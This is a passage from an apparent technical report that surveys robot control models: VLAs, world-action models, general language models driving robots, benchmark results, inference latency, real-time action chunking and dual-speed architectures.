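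This suggests that much of the work of generating a detailed picture is unnecessary for control. That work also takes time. An earlier comparison, summarised by Tang and colleagues, found that world-action models were slower than VLAs. They were more robust to changes in noise, lighting and layout, but weak against geometric changes. Tang and colleagues' own result partly contradicts this, since performance improved most under changed camera angles and not at all under changed layouts. The earlier study compared finished systems that differed in many ways, so the controlled result is better evidence about video prediction itself.

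Robustness also varies a lot between individual models, and predicting video doesn't guarantee it. In Fan and colleagues' RoboTwin table, FastWAM, a world-action model, drops from 77.8% in tidy scenes to 1.9% in randomised ones, while NEO-VLA drops only from 75.8% to 69.4%.

Tang and colleagues' experiments were of moderate size. On real-robot recordings, adding video generation cut the squared error in predicted actions by about 9%, but they did not run those policies on a robot. They also used the same starting model for every training goal they compared, so the comparison doesn't measure how much a robot gains from a model that has already learned from an enormous amount of video. The larger part of Runway's argument is about that gain, and it could still be right.

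The two approaches are starting to merge. The survey *Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) describes UniWAM, a world-action model that adds a reasoning module to its video generator. *What Matters for World Modeling in Vision-Language-Action Models?* (2026) tests ways of adding prediction to VLAs and finds that the best design depends on how long the task is, how much the scene changes and how many demonstrations are available.

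## What does a frontier model's general knowledge add to robot control?

Fan and colleagues' NEO-VLA succeeded far more often in changed scenes when its training also included questions about images. The largest general models contain much more knowledge than that training provided, including the names and uses of thousands of objects and the order in which to do things. A robot can use this knowledge if the model writes plans for another policy, outputs movements itself, or writes code and calls tools. All three methods have made robots better at finding the right object and working out what to do with it. Evidence on force, contact and precision is weaker, though it has changed a lot since September 2026.

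### From written plans to movements

Google's PaLM-E, from March 2023, was a language model that planned for robots. It received camera images as vectors placed among the words of its prompt, as OpenVLA later did. Given a picture of a kitchen and a request for a snack, PaLM-E might write "open the drawer", and a separate policy would move the arm. The model then received a new image and wrote the next step, or repeated the previous step if that step had failed.

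*PaLM-E* (2023) reports strong transfer in a simulated planning task with very little training data. A 12-billion-parameter version succeeded about 49% of the time when trained only on data from the robot in that task, and about 95% of the time when data from other robots and general images and text were added. Because these were all added at once, the experiment doesn't show how much of the gain came from general knowledge and how much from the other robots' data.

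The extra training also made the original language model worse, but much less so in the largest version. The 12-billion-parameter model lost 87.3% of its performance at generating language, while the 562-billion-parameter model lost 3.9%.

RT-2, which Google DeepMind presented in July 2023, had no separate policy. The same vision-language model that could answer questions about a photograph also output the arm's movements, as binned tokens. For comparison, RT-1 had learned from the same robot's recordings but had not started from a vision-language model. The two did about equally well on familiar tasks, but with unfamiliar objects, backgrounds and rooms, RT-2 succeeded 62% of the time and RT-1 32%. On instructions that required knowledge missing from the robot data, such as moving a drink can to a picture of a named celebrity or a banana to the answer to a sum, RT-2 succeeded 60% of the time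 and RT-1 17%.

RT-2 was also more than a thousand times larger than RT-1, which could explain some of the difference. *RT-2* (2023) therefore compares networks at a fixed size of 5 billion parameters. A network trained from scratch on robot data succeeded in 9% of the generalisation tests, against 42% for one that started from the web-trained model. Web pretraining clearly accounted for most of that gain.

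Web data seems to have widened the range of things RT-2 could act on, but RT-2 did not learn any new movements from the web. It could handle an object that appeared in no robot recording, but only with the kinds of grasp and push that the recordings contained. The new skills that RT-2-X later showed on the same robot came largely from another robot's recordings.

### Gemini Robotics

In March 2025, Google DeepMind introduced two robot models based on Gemini 2.0. Gemini Robotics-ER (for "embodied reasoning") works out where things are, where to grasp them and what to do next. Gemini Robotics is the VLA that produces the movements. The reasoning model could also do basic robot control by itself, either by writing code that called perception and control functions or by imitating a few example movements in its prompt, according to Turing Post. On a simulated two-armed robot, Gemini Robotics-ER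 succeeded 53% of the time by writing code, compared with 27% for the general Gemini 2.0 Flash.

The VLA's generalisation tests changed the look of the scene, the wording of the instruction, or the movement the task required. Google DeepMind reported that the model scored, on average, more than twice as high as other leading VLAs.

For harder manual tasks, the developers fine-tuned specialised versions on 2,000 to 5,000 demonstrations of each task. These versions could fold an origami fox or pack a lunch box, and succeeded 79% of the time on average. A version trained only on a task's own demonstrations, without the earlier training on varied robot data, could not do any of these tasks. General knowledge evidently could not replace physical practice here. The most delicate tasks also still needed separate tuning, which the second condition for replacement does not allow.

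Gemini Robotics 1.5, from September 2025, was trained on data from a pair of small robot arms, a pair of larger industrial arms and a humanoid. It could perform some tasks on one robot even though its training data showed only another robot doing them. It also generated brief text reasoning before moving, while a companion reasoning model planned longer tasks. The next reasoning model, ER 1.6, came out in April 2026. SiliconANGLE's *DeepMind launches Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6 to meet precise physical AI demands* (2026) describes it as a planning layer that can call VLAs, Google Search and other software as tools.

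Gemini Robotics ER 2 followed in July 2026. It watches continuous video, talks to people, splits a task into steps and passes each step to a VLA or another controller. It outputs only text, so it moves a robot by writing commands for other software. In one demonstration, its commands made Boston Dynamics' four-legged robot Spot fetch a snack. According to Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics ER 2* (2026), the model is based on Gemini 3.5 Flash, with extra training on embodied reasoning, and users must not rely on it for safety-critical work.

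Hansen and Xu (2026) report in *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* that ER 2 beat ER 1.6 at directing a real robot's VLA, a simulated robot's VLA and a person operating a robot by remote control. The last comparison is particularly informative because a person can carry out almost any sensible instruction, so a better result must come mostly from better planning and monitoring.

A planner also has to detect when a step is finished. In one test, ER 2 estimated from video frames how complete a task was, choosing among five ranges (0–20%, 20–40% and so on). It chose correctly 57.4% of the time, more often than the other models tested. It was much better at finding the moment of an important event, such as when to stop pouring coffee, with 91.3% accuracy and an average error of 0.96 seconds. A one-second error could make a cup overflow, though it is harmless when the robot is putting away a book.

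The VLA released at the same time, Gemini Robotics 2, controls a whole humanoid, including its legs and a five-fingered hand with 22 degrees of freedom. Parada (2026), in *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots*, shows it tying knots, sealing a ziplock bag and carrying a watering can to a shelf. A smaller version can adapt to a new two-armed robot in a few hours, typically with fewer than 200 examples, even if the robot's shape and sensors are very different. These abilities are impressive, but Parada gives no success rates, so we can't tell how reliable the model is or how much its general knowledge helps it tie knots.

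### Giving a chatbot the controls

Some developers skip robot training and connect a general model to a robot through software. In *Claude plays robotics* (July 2026), Berman, Ilie and colleagues tested this approach with several Claude models, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1. They gave the models different kinds of control over the same robots, so comparing the results can show where the difficulty lies.

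To control a simulated arm directly, a model received images and force readings from the gripper, then output seven numbers for the hand's next movement. The simulator paused while the model produced each output. The best model, Claude Mythos Preview, completed 5.5% of kitchen tasks such as putting a plate on a stove, and several other models completed none. Newer models often reached and touched the right object but failed to grasp or place it.

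One simple tool let the model move a small cross over the gripper camera's picture and look up which object was at that point and how far away it was. On ten of the tasks, this tool raised Mythos Preview's success rate from 6% to 32%. Depth maps and coloured outlines of the objects made little difference, although they contained similar information. This suggests that the model could often identify the object it needed but could not locate it precisely enough.

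Models controlled some mobile robots better by writing a program than by controlling them directly. Several models wrote controllers that balanced a simulated four-legged robot for nearly two seconds, but none got a fallen humanoid to stand up. When the models instead sent speed and turning commands to a trained walking policy, the best scored 54 out of 100 across eleven navigation tasks. The models often lost track of where the robot was, and a compass reading helped more consistently than any of the extra camera views.

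Berman and colleagues also paired the models with MolmoAct, a VLA that proposed each movement of the arm. The language model could accept, change or replace each proposal. This worked far better than direct control, but on 40 familiar tasks every pair did worse than MolmoAct alone. Mythos Preview did worse than two older Claude models because it overrode good proposals too often.

The result changed on three tasks that MolmoAct could not do. Several general models had some success, and Mythos Preview solved a significant portion. General knowledge therefore helped most on tasks that the VLA's training had not prepared it for, and tended to interfere where the VLA was already competent. The three new tasks came from scenes that MolmoAct knew, so they provide limited evidence about entirely new places.

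OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra soon did much better at direct control. 机器之心's *机器人领域的OpenAI，竟然是OpenAI自己？* (2026) describes tests in which Astra controlled a real arm costing about $150. Astra chose positions for the hand, and conventional software calculated the joint angles. Astra put a red block into a bowl in 19 of 20 attempts, but fitted a round puzzle piece into its slot in only 2 of 20. In a separate demonstration, it watched a recording of a person doing a new task, then repeated the task with an arm on the first try.

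The block and puzzle tasks require similar knowledge. Both instructions are simple, and a model that can identify a bowl can usually identify a round slot. The large difference in success suggests that the problem was alignment and contact, since a bowl tolerates an error of several centimetres and a slot may tolerate only a millimetre or two.

### The RoboDojo results

*RoboDojo* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, July 2026) is a benchmark that tests these abilities more systematically. It includes 42 simulated tasks for a two-armed robot, divided into five groups.

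| Group | Tasks | What the robot must do |
|---|---|---|
| Generalisation | 12 | Cope with new backgrounds, lighting, clutter and objects |
| Memory | 6 | Use something it saw earlier, such as an object that has left a conveyor belt |
| Long-horizon | 8 | Complete many steps in order, such as sorting several objects |
| Precision | 8 | Make small, accurate movements, such as putting tubes into narrow holes |
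| Open | 8 | Follow instructions for tasks missing from the training data |

The benchmark records the success rate and a score that credits partly finished tasks. The overall score is the average of the five groups, so the 12 generalisation tasks together count as much as the six memory tasks. Developers can train on 100 demonstrations of each task outside the open group. Even so, VLAs have performed poorly, and one recent advance raised the best average score from 13.07 to only 20.07.

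Auriga, a software framework built around GPT-6 Astra, scored 64.00 and succeeded in 57.74% of 6,300 attempts. It used no demonstrations and no tuning for the test tasks, and could not restart an attempt after a mistake. 机器之心's *具身RSI的真假之争* (2026) explains how it works. Separate vision models and camera geometry turn the images into measurements, so Astra can query an object's position, direction and size. Astra then specifies where the fingers should touch, how fast the arms should move and how to coordinate them. The software displays the planned path and possible collisions, and Astra can revise the plan before anything moves. During movement, the software compares the robot's actual position with the plan and stops if they differ too much. Astra then receives the latest measurements and continues.

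The same framework also controlled a different simulated robot, with one arm on a mobile base, in ten unfamiliar kitchens. It succeeded in 73.2% of 250 attempts at opening cupboards, turning knobs and similar tasks. The success rate was 92.2% for single skills and 62.5% for tasks that combined several. A VLA usually needs new demonstrations when the robot changes, so the framework's ability to switch robots is an advantage. Auriga nearly meets the second condition, which allows no tuning per task, but its separate vision models and motion software violate the fifth, which requires one system at run time.

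Auriga did best on the memory tasks, succeeding 92.99% of the time. It averaged about 49% on the other four groups of tasks, if its overall rate follows the benchmark's formula. Many VLAs have little or no memory, whereas Auriga keeps a searchable record of what it has seen and done. Some of its lead therefore comes from record-keeping and measurement, and the lead would probably be smaller if VLAs had the same tools.

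The Chinese AI company SenseTime released SenseNova-RoboRSI-27B, a 27-billion-parameter vision-language model for robots, in November 2026. The model chooses whether to call a VLA or write code to move the arm, and changes its approach according to the result. DoNews' *商汤发布机器人视觉语言模型SenseNova-RoboRSI-27B正式版* (2026) gives its average RoboDojo score as 34.7, about three and a half times the preview version's score and higher than GPT-6 Astra's.

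Astra must have scored below 34.7 in that comparison, but it scored 64.00 with Auriga. The most likely explanation is that Astra had different tools in the two tests. Berman and colleagues similarly found that a model's performance depended as much on the robot and the type of control as on the model. A RoboDojo score therefore measures a whole system, not what the model alone knows about robots. SenseTime's result does suggest that a much smaller model can benefit from training on when to use a VLA and when to write its own program.

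### Knowing what a pan is and lifting it

RoboColiseum, another simulated test, separates understanding from movement more clearly. It connected Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 4 Argon to robots through the same software. According to 新智元's *全球顶级角斗场RoboColiseum爆冷！Opus 5.5竟击败GPT6、Gemini 4*, the general models did much better than dedicated robot policies at following instructions and understanding space. But all four did worse than Paimon, a dedicated policy, at opening doors, pouring, stocking shelves and similar tasks.

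In one case, a general model recognised a pan but gripped it awkwardly and failed to lift it. When the researchers added a hint about holding the handles, the robot lifted it with both arms. The model could almost certainly have answered a question about what a pan's handles are for, but it did not use that knowledge to choose a grip until the prompt mentioned them. This kind of failure may be easier to fix than a lack of motor skill, since adding one sentence to the prompt was enough.

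Other failures came from missing feedback. When the researchers stopped reporting the difference between planned and actual movement to the model, success at following instructions fell from 90% to 80%, and the average number of planning decisions rose from 16.7 to 35.6. Without a record of earlier actions, the system put blocks into a box in only two of four layouts, compared with all four when it had the record. In both failures it picked up the block but kept repeating the same unsuccessful attempt to place it. These tests are small, but their results are consistent with Auriga's design, which gives the model a constant supply of measurements and a history of its mistakes.

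Precision has improved quickly with newer models. *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026), by Playground, a company that combines results from many robot benchmarks, found no measurable progress on precision tasks between August 2025 and August 2026. In the following three months, the leading system's odds rose 21-fold. Playground expresses its overall ratings as the odds of beating π0, so this doesn't mean that the success rate rose 21-fold. Language models now hold the top two places in its index, ahead of every dedicated robot policy.

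Models have made similar progress with soft objects on real robots. The robotics company XDOF runs Ember-0, a set of 16 two-arm tasks, each repeated 30 times. 量子位's *GPT-6.2 Astra再次暴击具身模型* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra averaged 19.6% and that GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 41.2% two months later. The newer model also tied a knot in a rope and spread out a T-shirt, which no AI model had done before on this test. Earlier models had failed the T-shirt task in all 143 valid attempts.

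These results are strong evidence that general models can do precise or contact-heavy work, but they don't establish that general knowledge caused the improvement. GPT-6.2 Astra may have better spatial perception, better judgement about when to retry, or more training on physical tasks than its predecessor, and any of these could help it handle a T-shirt. RT-2's developers were able to isolate the effect of web pretraining by training the same network with and without it. Nobody has published such a comparison for the latest models, and it would be very expensive to run.

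Simulated results are also weaker evidence about contact than about planning. Chen and colleagues point out that simulation can't fully reproduce contact forces, sensor noise and motor errors, which is why RoboDojo also has 18 tasks on real robots. A system that inserts tubes accurately in the simulator might still push too hard when it controls a real robot.

Complete jobs remain much harder than single tasks. GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 both scored zero on manipulation in Robots' Last Exam, a new test based on work such as making milk tea and coffee, according to 新浪科技's *具身操控双双封0！这份考卷把Fable、Astra丢进真实职场「做奶茶、打咖啡、当收银」* (2026). Such jobs require many physical steps in a row. If a robot completed each of ten steps 80% of the time and could not recover from a failure, it would finish the job only about 11% of the time. Even if a general model planned every step correctly, the robot would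 still fail most attempts because of errors in carrying out the steps.

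## Can a large model react fast enough to control a robot?

A robot that takes 50 commands a second needs one every 20 milliseconds, and a vision-language-action model with billions of parameters usually takes longer than that to produce its output. Developers work around this by having the model predict many actions at once, or by having a smaller network make the fast corrections. Both methods produce smooth motion from a slow model, but the robot may still react to unexpected events much more slowly than its command rate suggests.

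### Where the time goes

*PhyAI* (2026), a paper on running robot models locally and in the cloud, divides the delay between camera and motors into five parts:

delay = observation + transfer + queueing + inference + actuation

The camera must first capture an image and send it to the computer that runs the model. If that computer serves several robots, the request may wait in a queue. Inference is the time the model takes to compute a result, and actuation lasts until the robot's low-level controller accepts that result.

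For flow-matching models such as π0, *Same Path, Less Time* (2026) splits inference further:

inference = T_VL + K · T_step

T_VL is the time for one pass through the vision-language backbone, including its image encoder. T_step is the time for one pass through the action expert, which runs K times. *How Fast Can I Run My VLA?* (Jiang, Clemons and colleagues, 2026) estimated these times in milliseconds for π0 with three cameras and K = 10.

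| Computer | Image encoder | Language model | Action expert | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jetson Thor, mounted on the robot | 6.1 | 20.3 | 26.2 | 52.6 |
| RTX 4090, a desktop graphics card | 4.0 | 19.8 | 7.3 | 31.1 |
| B100, a data-centre chip | 0.4 | 1.9 | 0.9 | 3.2 |

These predictions are best cases, and an optimised program on the RTX 4090 reached 73 to 83% of the predicted speed. On the Jetson Thor, the total would be about 29 milliseconds even with a single refinement step, so no choice of K meets a 20-millisecond deadline.

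A second of two-armed movement requires 700 binned tokens, and producing them one at a time would take about 328 milliseconds on the B100, a hundred times as long as π0's method. Delay also grows roughly in proportion to model size. Jiang and colleagues estimate that a 9-billion-parameter version of π0 would run only 3.9 times a second on the Jetson Thor, and an 81-billion-parameter version 9.6 times a second on the B100.

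### Action chunks and old images

A slow model can control a fast robot if it predicts actions in chunks. If each pass produces 50 actions and the robot uses 50 a second, one pass covers a second of movement. Longer chunks add little inference time, because the action expert spends most of its time fetching weights from memory, and it has to fetch them however many actions it predicts. On the B100, increasing the chunk from 50 to 250 actions would lengthen inference by only 11%.

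When a model predicts actions in chunks, the later actions in each chunk depend on old images. *π0.7* (Ai, Amin and colleagues) describes a newer VLA from Physical Intelligence, with a 4-billion-parameter backbone and an 860-million-parameter action expert. It predicts 50 actions at a time, but the robot executes only 15 or 25 of them before the model starts on a new chunk. During training, the developers simulate delays of up to 12 steps, or 240 milliseconds at 50 commands a second.

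Suppose the robot executes 25 actions per chunk and the delay is at that maximum. Someone moves a cup just after the cameras take their pictures.

- **0 ms:** The model starts on a chunk, using images of the cup in its old place.
- **240 ms:** That chunk takes effect. It still aims at the old place.
- **500 ms:** Twenty-five steps have passed, so the model starts again with new images.
- **740 ms:** The new chunk takes effect, and the motion can change for the first time.

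A robot can take up to s + d steps to react when a cup moves, where s is the number of actions it executes per chunk and d is the delay in steps. With 15 actions per chunk and a delay of 12 steps, that is 27 steps, or 540 milliseconds. If the cup moves just before the cameras take their pictures, the wait is 240 milliseconds.

The delay in practice may be shorter than the training maximum. Physical Intelligence measured 108 milliseconds, or about five steps, for the related π0.6. With that delay, the longest waits would be 400 and 600 milliseconds. Waits that long are still too slow for some accidents, since a cup that falls from a 75-centimetre table hits the floor in about 390 milliseconds. During the wait, a simple feedback controller keeps the joints near their targets, but it does not use the cameras.

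Other systems wait longer before replanning. *CLIFT* (2026) describes a humanoid running Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics On-Device model, which predicts 1.6 seconds of movement and replans only after the robot has executed all of it. If something unexpected happens just as the robot starts this sequence, its planned arm movements cannot change in response for at least 1.6 seconds.

### Real-time chunking

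A robot that finishes one chunk of actions and then waits for the next keeps stopping and starting. If it keeps moving while the model computes the next chunk, the new chunk may not fit the current movement. For example, if the old chunk takes the arm above an obstacle and the new one takes it below, switching halfway would jerk the arm, and averaging the two could make it hit the obstacle.

In *Real-Time Execution of Action Chunking Flow Policies*, Black, Galliker and Levine (2025) proposed real-time chunking as a solution. It generates a new chunk much as one would fill in a missing region of a photograph, making the new part match what is already there. With chunks of 50 actions, 25 of them executed, and a delay of six steps, it works as follows.

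1. After 25 steps, the system takes the latest images and the 25 actions left over from the old chunk. It predicts the coming delay cautiously, by using the longest of several recent delays.
2. The robot will execute the first six leftover actions before the new chunk is ready. The system freezes these actions, giving each a weight of 1.
3. The other 19 leftover actions can still change, so their weights fall from 0.88 to nearly 0. The last 25 actions of the new chunk have no counterpart in the old one and get a weight of 0.
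4. At each refinement step, the system estimates what the finished chunk will look like. It compares this estimate with the leftover actions and adjusts the predicted velocity to reduce the weighted difference.
5. When the chunk is finished, the robot skips the actions whose time has passed and continues from there.

Freezing alone doesn't work as well because the adjustment in step 4 is imperfect, and with only a few frozen actions, the new chunk can still switch to a different route. The gradually falling weights keep the new chunk closer to the old plan while leaving room for corrections.

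Black and colleagues tested real-time chunking with π0.5 on six tasks for a two-armed robot, including lighting a candle with a match, plugging in network cables and folding laundry. They also added 100 or 200 milliseconds of delay to imitate a larger model or a distant server. With real-time chunking, the robot's rate of progress did not fall even with the longer added delay. When the robot paused between chunks, its progress slowed steadily as the delay grew. With added delay, two methods that averaged overlapping chunks made the arms shake enough to trigger the robot's protective stop.

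Real-time chunking also made fewer mistakes. It finished parts of tasks sooner than the pausing robot, even after the researchers subtracted the pauses. Its advantage in final score was large on the candle task, the only one that did not allow retries. Each combination of task, method and delay had only ten trials, but the full experiment covered 480 trials and 28 hours of robot time.

Step 4 requires extra calculation at every refinement step, which raised the model's computing time from 76 to 97 milliseconds. Black, Ren and colleagues (2025) removed this extra calculation in *Training-Time Action Conditioning for Efficient Real-Time Chunking* by training the model to continue from committed actions.

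In the newer form, the developers choose a random delay d during training and add no noise to the first d actions of a recorded chunk. The model receives those actions as input and learns to predict only the rest, because the loss excludes the first d. At run time, the system puts the committed actions in those first positions, and no correction is needed.

In simulated throwing, catching and balancing tasks, the training-time form did better than the older form at delays of two steps or more, and its lead grew with the delay. It did very slightly worse at delays of zero or one step. On real robots building boxes and making espresso, the two forms had similar success rates and speeds, but the training-time form cut the total delay from 135 to 108 milliseconds. π0.7 uses the training-time form, whose main drawback is that developers have to decide during training which delays to prepare for.

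### When the target keeps moving

Real-time chunking makes successive chunks of actions consistent, but it does not reduce the delay between capturing an image and acting on it. The tests on real robots used objects such as matches, shirts and network cables, which mostly stay still until the robot touches them, so these tests provide little evidence about what happens when a target moves by itself.

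*VLALagBench* (Wen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) measured how delay affects success in a simulator with controlled delays. It tested π0.5 at 20 commands a second, with five actions executed per chunk. When the target barely moved, a delay of 200 milliseconds changed success by only a few percentage points. When a plate moved at 10 centimetres a second, a delay of 100 milliseconds cut success at placing a bowl on it from 71.5% to 40.5%. Success at picking up a bowl moving at the same speed fell less, from 86.5% to 74.0%.

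Delay does harm in two ways. The target moves after the cameras take their pictures, and a robot that pauses for each chunk falls behind. Wen and colleagues found that both effects resemble a faster target. They multiply the target's speed by

λ = 1 + a · (age − age₀) / age₀ + b · (paused steps / executed steps)

where age is the average age of the images behind the robot's actions, and age₀ is the same average with no delay. The numbers a and b measure how sensitive a task is to old images and to pauses. For the moving plate, a is 0.33 and b is 0.32. A delay of 200 milliseconds is four steps, which raises the average age from two steps to six and adds four paused steps for every five executed. This gives λ = 1.92, so a plate moving at 10 centimetres a second is about as difficult as one moving at 19 without delay.

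If the robot keeps moving while the model computes, the last term disappears and λ falls to 1.66. For pulling open a drawer on a moving cabinet, where a is −0.03 and b is 1.41, the same change lowers λ from 2.07 to about 0.94. Pauses caused almost all the harm on the drawer task, so continuous motion removes almost all of it. On the plate task, old images caused most of the harm. For delays left out of the fitting, the formula predicted π0.5's success rate to within about six percentage points.

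More frequent images can help as much as faster inference. With a delay of 50 milliseconds, starting a new chunk of actions at every step raised success on a faster-moving plate from 51.5% to 70.0%. The robot doing this used newer images, on average, than a robot with no delay that replanned only every five steps.

π0.5 had learned this benchmark's tasks from demonstrations with still objects, which may exaggerate the problem. But Wen and colleagues also tested DynamicVLA, a model trained on moving objects. A delay of 240 milliseconds lowered the speed at which it failed half its attempts from 21 to 13 centimetres a second for dropping a can into a box, and from 8 to 5 for picking one up. These robots also paused during inference. Training on moving objects evidently doesn't remove the effect of delay.

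### Two networks at two speeds

In a dual-system design, the robot can respond without waiting for the large network to finish. Figure's *Helix* describes a controller for the upper body of the company's humanoid robots. Seven to nine times a second, a 7-billion-parameter vision-language model called System 2 processes the scene and the instruction and condenses the result into a single vector (a list of numbers). System 1, with 80 million parameters, reads the latest vector and its own camera images and outputs commands 200 times a second.

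System 1 therefore uses each vector for about 22 to 29 commands. If an object slips, System 1 can respond using its own images without waiting for System 2. The robot takes longer to respond to a new instruction because only System 2 processes language. At seven passes a second, an instruction that arrives just after a pass has begun waits up to 143 milliseconds for the next pass and another 143 for that pass to finish.

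Standard cameras take 24 to 60 pictures a second, so with such a camera, most of the 200 commands a second would reflect new joint readings but not a new image.

Figure's *Introducing Helix 02* describes a version that controls the whole body. System 1 still runs 200 times a second, but its targets now go to System 0, a third network with 10 million parameters. System 0 runs 1,000 times a second and handles balance and contact. Figure trained it in simulation and used it to replace 109,504 lines of hand-written code. The company shows a robot walking around a kitchen and loading a dishwasher for four minutes. This demonstrates that the three networks can work together at different speeds, but not how often the robot succeeds.

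NVIDIA's *GR00T N1* (2025) also has a System 2, which is a vision-language model, and a System 1, which is a diffusion transformer that generates the movements. But Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupled Asynchronous System for Humanoids (DASH)*, include GR00T N1 among designs that developers typically train and run in step, so the fast part has to wait for the slow one.

DASH, from the robotics company XPENG, separates the action network from the backbone. The action network has its own image encoder and uses the backbone's most recent output. In training, the developers pair current images for the action network with backbone outputs from up to several frames earlier, so it learns to handle the mismatch. In simulation, enlarging the backbone from 0.8 to 8 billion parameters slowed a conventional version from 9.7 to 4.1 updates a second, while DASH stayed at 20. DASH also succeeded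 more often at every size, by 1.0 to 5.9 percentage points. On a real humanoid, it completed 23 of 24 pick-and-place attempts, compared with 16 of 24 for the conventional version.

The simulated gains are small for such a large difference in update rate. Most of the benefit probably depends on whether a task needs quick corrections. The speed gain depends on the fast part being small. Jiang and colleagues estimate that running π0's two parts separately on a Jetson Thor would raise its rate only from 19 to 28 updates a second, because its 300-million-parameter action expert takes half the computing time. Helix's System 1 is less than a third of that size.

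### Running the policy from a data centre

A robot can also use a faster computer over a network. Jiang and colleagues estimate that running π0 on a B100 over a 5G connection would have a delay of 28 milliseconds, about half the delay of running it on a Jetson Thor on the robot itself. With a 4G connection and a distant data centre, the delay would be 273 milliseconds. A robot that waited for each answer would get fewer than four answers a second. If it kept sending images without waiting, it could get about 50 a second, but each would be based on an image about a quarter of a second old.

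Wen and colleagues simulated four arrangements with π0.5, using a plate moving at 7.5 centimetres a second and the best schedule for each arrangement.

| Where the model runs | Delay | Success |
|---|---|---|
| On the robot, Jetson AGX Thor | 73 ms | 84.5% |
| Nearby RTX 4090 over WiFi 7 | 38 ms | 95.0% |
| Shared H100 over 5G, at most five requests a second | 43 ms | 82.0% |
| H100 in a distant data centre | 218 ms | 41.5% |

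The shared H100 has nearly the same delay as the RTX 4090 but a much lower success rate, because the robot can't update its plan as often. A company that serves many robots from one chip may therefore save money, but its robots may be less precise.

Google DeepMind split its first Gemini Robotics model between a backbone in the cloud and a smaller decoder on the robot. *Gemini Robotics* (2025) reports that the developers cut the backbone's response time from seconds to under 160 milliseconds, and that the decoder compensates for the remaining delay. The full system takes about 250 milliseconds to turn images into actions. Because it produces several actions at a time, the robot still receives 50 commands a second, but it receives about 12 of them before a new image can affect what it does.

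This division can be inefficient. If π0's backbone ran on a server and its action expert on the robot, the server would have to send the backbone's stored attention results for every image patch and word. Jiang and colleagues estimate that this transfer alone would take 44 milliseconds over WiFi 7 and 258 over 5G, so running everything on the robot would be faster. A design that sends one short vector, as Helix does between its two onboard chips, would avoid most of that delay.

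*Latency-Tolerant Cloud-Edge Collaborative Vision-Language-Action Models via Emergent Representational Specialization* (2026) points out that the returned results also describe an old scene, even if the robot combines them with fresh sensor readings. *Speculative Policy Orchestration* (2026) tries to hide the delay by having a model in the cloud forecast how the scene will change and send a series of future arm positions, which the robot stores and follows. This should work well while the forecast is accurate, but the model cannot predict that a person will suddenly reach across the table.

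Other work in 2026 shortens the delay or trains the policy to cope with it. Wen and colleagues report that FlashRT, a faster program for running π0.5, cut the model's 99th-percentile response time from 61 to 33 milliseconds on an RTX 4090 and from 66 to 18 on an H100. *ElegantVLA* (2026) speeds up a GR00T-based policy by reusing earlier computation during suitable phases of a task. *Reinforcement Learning for Real-Time Vision-Language-Action Policies* (2026) fine-tunes the model by trial and error with the delay included, without making the model faster. For robots with no reliable connection, Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics On-Device 2* offers a smaller VLA that runs locally.

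### Is a system with several speeds one model?

Helix can reasonably be described as one model with two speeds, although its two networks, System 1 and System 2, share no weights. Whether such a system counts as one model depends mostly on what passes between its parts, and in Helix that is a vector whose meaning the networks learned together. Figure trained both with a single loss, and errors in System 1's commands also changed System 2's weights. Figure says it can develop the networks separately, but a replacement for System 2 would produce vectors that System 1 had not been trained on, so System 1 would probably need retraining.

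DASH is more modular. Its developers left a ready-made vision-language model unchanged and trained only the action network, which let them use vision-language models of different sizes. The action network still has to learn to use each model's internal results. GR00T N1 lies between these designs, since Wang and colleagues report that NVIDIA froze its language model but trained the action part end to end.

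The parts are easier to exchange when the signals between them mean the same thing outside the system. For example, System 0 in Helix 02 receives joint targets, which another controller could also follow. Helix 02 does not meet the fifth condition for replacement because a separately trained network keeps the robot balanced, although Figure calls it "a single neural system". Gemini Robotics 2 also does not meet the condition when a reasoning model plans the task and passes written steps to the VLA. Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics 2* describes each model as having "a specialist role" within one system.

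π0.7 can go either way. Its backbone and action expert, connected as in π0, run as one VLA. For some tasks, a second network writes the next instruction and a third, based on a 14-billion-parameter image generator, draws what the scene should look like a few seconds later. Both run in the background so that the VLA doesn't have to wait. A person can supply the instructions instead, and the model also works without the pictures.

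Unlike Drexler's services, which divide work by task, these systems divide it by speed. The 80-million-parameter network in Helix handles every object the robot picks up, and System 0 in Helix 02 supports walking, reaching and carrying. A new household job doesn't require another network, so an owner may have to maintain three networks, but not one for each job.

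## Can one manipulation model match models tuned for a single task?

One robot model is much easier to maintain than twenty tuned ones, but replacing them brings little benefit if the single model performs worse. For years, developers got their best results by tuning a model separately for each task. In April 2026, Physical Intelligence reported that a single model, π0.7, matched the company's own tuned specialist models at making espresso, building boxes and folding laundry, without being tuned for those tasks. The strength of that result depends on how the company made the comparison and how the model acquired its skill.

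### What a fair comparison needs

Both models should run on the same robot, with the same objects in the same starting positions. These conditions are hard to match. *RoboChallenge* (Yakefu, Xie and colleagues, 2025) describes a service that tests outside developers' models on real robots over the internet. In the team's experience, the measured success rate can swing from 0% to 100% with the same objects, task and model. When a model's own developers placed the objects, they gradually came to favour positions where it had just succeeded, which raised its score. RoboChallenge's testers therefore match each scene to a reference picture laid over the live camera image.

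The test also needs enough trials. If a robot succeeds in 7 of 10 attempts, the 95% confidence interval for its true success rate runs from about 40% to 89%. With 35 successes in 50 attempts, it runs from 56% to 81%. *Beyond Binary Success* (2026) reports that testers can tell two policies apart sooner if they score progress through a task instead of recording only success or failure.

A success rate ignores speed, so some comparisons add throughput, the number of successes per hour:

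throughput = 3,600 · success rate / average seconds per attempt

Most laundries would prefer a robot that folds 90% of shirts correctly at two minutes each to one that folds 95% correctly at three minutes each, because the faster robot produces 27 correctly folded shirts an hour and the slower one produces 19.

### Small policies and early generalists

Two designs from 2023 became common starting points for single-task policies. ACT (Action Chunking with Transformers) uses a small transformer to predict a short sequence of actions from camera images and joint positions. Diffusion Policy starts with random numbers and refines them into a movement over several steps, much as π0's action expert does. Developers usually train each from scratch on demonstrations of one task. These policies can learn complicated movements that involve a lot of contact, but they often fail when the scene differs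 from the demonstrations.

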